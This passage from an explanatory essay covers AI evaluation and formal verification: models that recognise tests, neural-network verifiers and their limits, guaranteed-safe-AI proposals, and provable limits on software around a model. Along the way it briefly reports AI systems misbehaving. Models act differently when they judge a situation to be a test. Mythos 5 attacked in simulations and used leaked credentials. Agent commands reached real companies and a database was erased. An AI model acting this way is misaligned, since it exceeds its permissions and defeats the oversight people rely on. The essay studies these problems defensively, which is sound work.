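Other experiments have found smaller or less consistent effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes work by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed statements about being tested in the written reasoning of models with public weights. These edits had at most a small effect on the models' answers. Abdelnabi and Salem adjusted models' internal activity to change their awareness of tests, and found effects that differed in size and direction from one model to another. Testers therefore have no standard correction to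 apply to a score.

Testers can give bad results more weight than good ones. AISI's researchers re-created their incident in simulation, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model states in its reasoning that the situation is simulated. That seems right, because a model that acts badly whenever it decides a situation is simulated may mistake a real system for a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model can recognise the test. Monitoring a model in use can catch some of what the tests missed, but *How AI systems are becoming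 harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Interpretability may be able to fix some tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They knew what the result should be because they had trained the difference into the model. A developer checking an ordinary model would not know this.

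### Conditions nobody thought to test

If a model is frozen and its conditions of use can be reproduced, testers can in principle measure any behaviour they can recognise, as precisely as their budget allows, without understanding how the model works. The shop could even test the model on real complaints, with a clerk checking each reply before it goes out. The tests would then match current use exactly, and the model could not distinguish testing from ordinary use as long as its input did not reveal the clerk's checks.

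But the results would describe only current use. Jones and colleagues make the same point about trial releases, which can reduce the mismatch between tests and use but can't account for changes over time. At the shop, what customers write could change, or the notes an agent has saved.

The hardest part is deciding which conditions to reproduce. Anthropic has added impossible cybersecurity exercises to its pre-release tests, and thinks other gaps probably remain. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features of a situation might affect an agent's behaviour, such as whether its task is possible and whether a real company shares its target's name. Those features can combine in more than a million ways. Getting the 0.1% bound for each combination separately would take about 3 billion clean runs, and each run in the four incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours.

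## What formal verification could remove

A single proof could cover all of those combinations without running the agent once. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification on every input in a stated set. Such a claim has three parts, and the shop's two-weight sorter gives a simple example:

- The system: a weight of +2 for "charged", a weight of −3 for "late", and the formula that turns the score into a choice of desk.
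- The set of inputs: every complaint that contains both words.
- The specification: the complaint goes to the delivery desk.

The proof takes one line, because 2 − 3 is negative. But suppose the shop wants to know whether every complaint about a fee goes to billing. The sorter's arithmetic is just as simple, but nobody can prove or refute the claim until someone defines exactly which texts count as "about a fee".

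A verifier is software that looks for such proofs. It usually searches for a counterexample, meaning an input in the set that breaks the specification (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time. Researchers most often study local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular input, such as a photograph, changes the network's answer.

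### A proof by hand

Suppose the shop uses a tiny network to decide how many pounds to offer for a late parcel. Its inputs are the parcel's lateness, *a*, and its price, *b*, each on a scale from −1 to 1. It has two ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into 0, and it adds their outputs:

*h*₁ = max(0, *a* + *b*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *a* − *b*)

payment = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The shop wants a limit on the payment that holds for every possible parcel. Interval bound propagation finds one by working out the lowest and highest value that each unit could have, one layer at a time. Since *a* and *b* both lie between −1 and 1, *a* + *b* lies between −2 and 2, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same ranges hold for *a* − *b* and *h*₂. This proves that the payment always lies between £0 and £4.

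The true maximum is only £2. The unit *h*₁ reaches 2 only when *a* and *b* are both 1, and then *h*₂ is 0. The method misses this because it treats the two units as if they could vary independently. It therefore can't determine whether the payment ever exceeds £3, although it never does.

Each extra layer can repeat the mistake. Vorobyov and Ilyushin show this with the same weights but no ReLUs. One layer computes *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, and the next adds the results to get 2*a*, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4. If ten successive layers each took the sum and difference of their two inputs, the true range would become 32 times as wide as at the start, and the calculated range 1,024 times as wide. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) calls this the wrapping effect. The bounds remain true, but they soon become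 too wide to prove anything useful.

A method called CROWN does better by keeping track of the original inputs. It replaces each ReLU with straight lines that the ReLU never crosses. When *z* lies between −2 and 2, max(0, *z*) is never more than (*z* + 2)/2. Using this for both units gives

payment ≤ (*a* + *b* + 2)/2 + (*a* − *b* + 2)/2 = *a* + 2 ≤ 3

The two *b* terms cancel, which proves the shop's £3 limit. To find the exact maximum, a verifier can split the problem into cases according to which units are on. With both on, the payment is 2*a*. With one on, it is *a* + *b* or *a* − *b*, and with neither on, it is 0. None of these exceeds 2. Two units make four cases, but the number doubles with each further unit, which is consistent with the finding that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete. Practical verifiers therefore try to split on as few units as possible.

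Developers can also make a network easier to verify by penalising wide bounds during training. In one test in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), intervals alone proved that such a network's error rate was at most 2.92%, and a more sophisticated method lowered that limit to 2.23%.

### What current verifiers can handle

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ranked 13 tools on 30 sets. The tool α,β-CROWN won both times with improved versions of the methods above. In the main part of the 2026 competition,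 it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, finding proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for the other 1,182.

These are some of the networks in the 2026 problems:

| Network | Approximate number of weights | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | All points in a box around a sentence's paraphrases get the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice to turn meets a rule throughout a range of flight conditions |
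| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes to a picture's pixels don't change its label |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing one or more pixels of a picture doesn't change its label |

A language model with a trillion weights is about 7,000 times the size of VGGNet-16 and more than 13 million times the size of the vision transformers, whose design is closer to its own. The properties are also narrow, since a proof about one photograph and its near neighbours doesn't cover other photographs. α,β-CROWN's 94% success rate doesn't carry over to other networks, because the entrants helped choose the problems.

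The proof for the sentence classifier, which looks like the closest case to a chatbot, covers only a small network that reads a list of 30 numbers. A language model produces that list from each sentence, and the proof doesn't cover this step. If the language model places a new paraphrase outside the verified box, the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

Training a network to be provably robust may also make it less accurate. One set of problems uses networks trained this way on small photographs. For a guarantee covering changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel, a network labelled 84% of the photographs correctly, and the verifier could prove the guarantee for 66%. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

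Verifiers can make mistakes. The tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but chips round numbers, so a network may break a rule near a boundary even when a verifier has correctly proved that rule for exact arithmetic. In the long term, the organisers aim to require proofs that another program can check.

#### Attempts on language models

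Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that their verifiers don't yet scale to a full language model. They checked GPT-2 one layer at a time to bound how much an interpretable imitation of each layer, like those used to trace circuits, could differ from the original when words in a sentence were replaced with synonyms. The gap was substantial in every layer and larger in the later ones.

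In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed all of GPT-2 (124 million weights), which they believe nobody had done before. But they allowed only tiny changes to the numbers that represent each token. By their calibration, these changes were 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the range contained no other actual text. Part of the calculation also relied on sampled estimates with a safety margin, so the result is weaker than a full proof.

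Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, take one prompt at a time, search the tree of possible replies for harmful ones, and add up their probabilities. If the shop found two replies that wrongly promise a refund, with probabilities of 0.2% and 0.1%, the true chance of such a promise would be at least 0.3%. This method works for state-of-the-art models, but it gives only a lower limit on the chance of harm. To show that a model is safe, the shop needs an upper limit. Nazeri and colleagues get one by sampling, which gives the same kind of statistical bound as ordinary testing.

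### Guaranteed safe AI

Even a perfect verifier for networks would only connect inputs with outputs. Jer Crane's problem was what his database software did with a command, and no description of the model contains that. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore propose a system with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
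- a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or proves an upper limit on the chance that it won't

Nobody has to understand the AI or predict its output, since the verifier can check the output instead. For example, a language model might translate a program from C into Rust. The specification would require the two programs to do the same thing and the new one to be free of certain security flaws. The world model would describe the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. If the verifier rejects a translation, the language model can try again.

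The largest test of the idea, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, has changed direction. It was set up by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder where Dalrymple worked. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the 2024 version aimed to show that leading AI models could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. AI then advanced faster than ARIA had expected. By November 2025, the programme had dropped its machine-learning strand and widened its work on proof tools from the control of physical systems to software and hardware in general (ARIA, 2025). Much of the effort has moved from verifying AI to using it to verify ordinary programs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure, including software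 that contains AI agents.

### Can anyone specify "harmless"?

Critics object that nobody can write a specification for "harmless", and Dalrymple and colleagues largely agree. Whether a chatbot's advice does harm depends on too many facts about the person who follows it to list, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler specification may fail to rule out the harm it targets. The shop could prove that its model never writes the word "refund", and the model could still promise a customer their money back. A more capable system may be better at satisfying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

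One reply is to start with harms that people can define. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and computers that provably block logins without the right credentials. This is a good but partial reply, because it gives up on defining "harmless" as a whole.

They also suggest writing the specification as a logical formula and using a neural network to interpret its difficult words. Nazeri and colleagues similarly leave the definition of "harmful" to an outside judge, which may be a neural network. A proof would then guarantee only that the judge approves of the model's replies. A neural judge also learns its standards from examples, so it may misjudge an unusual reply as badly as the shop's sorter misjudged the late fee.

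Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what a system should aim for. But a developer can train a model on examples of good replies without defining "good". The resulting model may behave well, though nobody can prove that it is harmless.

### When the world model is wrong

A safety proof applies to the real world only to the extent that its model of the world is accurate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a priority but notes that sound models based on physical laws are still hard to build. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that errors in what a system observes, remembers or predicts can lead to unsafe decisions, so predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety. For example, a model that predicts road conditions correctly 99.9% of the time could still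 be wrong about ice, and a car relying on it could crash.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps still holds with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)^*n*

With *ε* at one in a million, a guarantee over 1,000 steps holds 99.9% of the time, but with *ε* at one in 1,000, it holds only 37% of the time. The hard part is finding a trustworthy value for *ε*, especially in new conditions. Because people's behaviour is hard to model, one suggestion is to prove that the specification holds for everything a person might do within some broad set.

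They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. That doesn't quite follow, because an AI may succeed by reacting to events as they happen, and people may be unable to read any model it has. Their most general reply is that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and in a world model they are at least explicit.

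Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises in 2026 show how much can depend on one such assumption. Suppose someone had used a world model in which the test machines had no internet connection to prove that Claude's commands couldn't reach any real company. Even a flawless proof wouldn't have prevented the break-ins, because the machines did have a connection. Writing the assumption down would have given the engineers something to check. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitors that keep checking such assumptions while a system runs and switch to a backup if an assumption fails.

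### What a 17-million-line proof shows about cost

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that strong guarantees take a great deal of expert labour, even for fairly simple software. They expected AI to do much of that work, since a short program can check a proof however hard the proof was to find. That expectation started to look reasonable in 2026. Understanding AI reported that November, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that Levent Alpöge had used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also from November,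 confirms a later version of 76,000 lines.

So a proof can be trustworthy even if it is far too long for anyone to read, and AI can now do work that used to make long proofs impractical. The first proof may also be much longer than necessary, in this case by a factor of more than 200.

But mathematicians already knew exactly what they wanted to prove, and it is true. A developer who wants to prove that a model never promises refunds may find that it sometimes does, which makes the claim impossible to prove. The Riemann hypothesis also requires no model of the world. And a trained network may behave well because of many small accidents of training, with no general reason that a proof could use. If a proof needed one line for each weight, a model with a trillion weights would need nearly 60,000 times as many lines as Alpöge's first version. Work on small transformers suggests that understanding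 a network can shorten the proof, but the shorter proof gives a weaker guarantee.

The verification competition provides more direct evidence. Ladner and colleagues report that two people built the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, by having Claude write the code over two months. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 main problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers. AI has clearly reduced the work of building a verifier, but Vibecheck was still tested on the same fairly small networks as the other entries.

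### Proving limits around the model

The shop can avoid most of these difficulties by proving something about the software around the model instead. Suppose an agent can ask to pay refunds, but a short program has to approve each payment. The program keeps the day's total, *S*, which starts at 0. When the agent asks for a refund of *r* pounds, the program applies one rule:

approve only if *r* > 0 and *S* + *r* ≤ 1,000

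If it approves, it adds *r* to *S*. The total starts the day within the limit, and no approval can push it past the limit, so it never exceeds £1,000. The proof doesn't depend on weights, prompts or random draws, so it holds for every model, including one with a trillion weights that nobody understands. The shop still can't predict who will get a refund, but it can be sure of the most it will lose to refunds in a day.

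The limit would even work for the software in the earlier example, which pays out a million pounds for a complaint with a rare hash. Testing would almost certainly miss such a complaint, but the shop doesn't need to find it if the payment has to go through the checker.

A checker works only if the agent has no way round it. A program that searched Crane's commands for the word "delete" would have been easy to evade by accident, because software can erase a database in many ways. It would be safer for the database to refuse every destructive request from the agent's account. Even then, the agent might come across and use someone else's password, as Claude Mythos 5 did with leaked credentials. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) concludes that limits on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. One result it lists is that a consistent formal system cannot, in general,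 prove its own soundness, so people eventually have to trust some checker that hasn't proved itself sound. The £1,000 rule is still a theorem about the program, but the computer might not run the program correctly, and some payments might not go through it.

Refusing an action is not always safe either. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow by 5 metres per second each second needs 40 metres to stop. If the backup takes half a second to react, it has to take over at least 50 metres before an obstacle. A proof about the backup therefore needs a world model of brakes and roads, though a much simpler one than a proof about everything the driving system might do would need.

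#### Limits that survive learning

A proof about a network's weights may fail as soon as the weights change. Suppose the compensation network keeps learning and its weight for lateness in *h*₁ rises from 1 to 2. For a very late, expensive parcel, with *a* and *b* both 1, *h*₁ is now 3, so the old proof of a £2 maximum no longer holds. The shop could verify the network again after every update, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a model of their surroundings which a verifier can analyse as they learn. A simpler option is to add a fixed final step:

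payment = min(3, *h*₁ + *h*₂)

The network can then never offer more than £3, whatever it learns. Similarly, the lift that learns where to wait will always wait on a floor from 15 to 30 if a fixed step moves any lower choice up to 15 and any higher one down to 30. Its maker can prove this without predicting calls. The same method works for an agent whose saved notes change from day to day, as long as neither the agent nor its notes can alter the limit.

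When there are too many possible inputs to test one by one, only a proof can rule out every exception. Even after 3 million tests without a failure, the agent could still issue one unwanted refund per million complaints. The refund checker guarantees that the daily total never exceeds £1,000, but it guarantees nothing else. The agent could still send the whole £1,000 to a fraudster every day, or insult every customer who writes in. To rule out those failures by proof, the shop would first have to think of them and find a way to define them.
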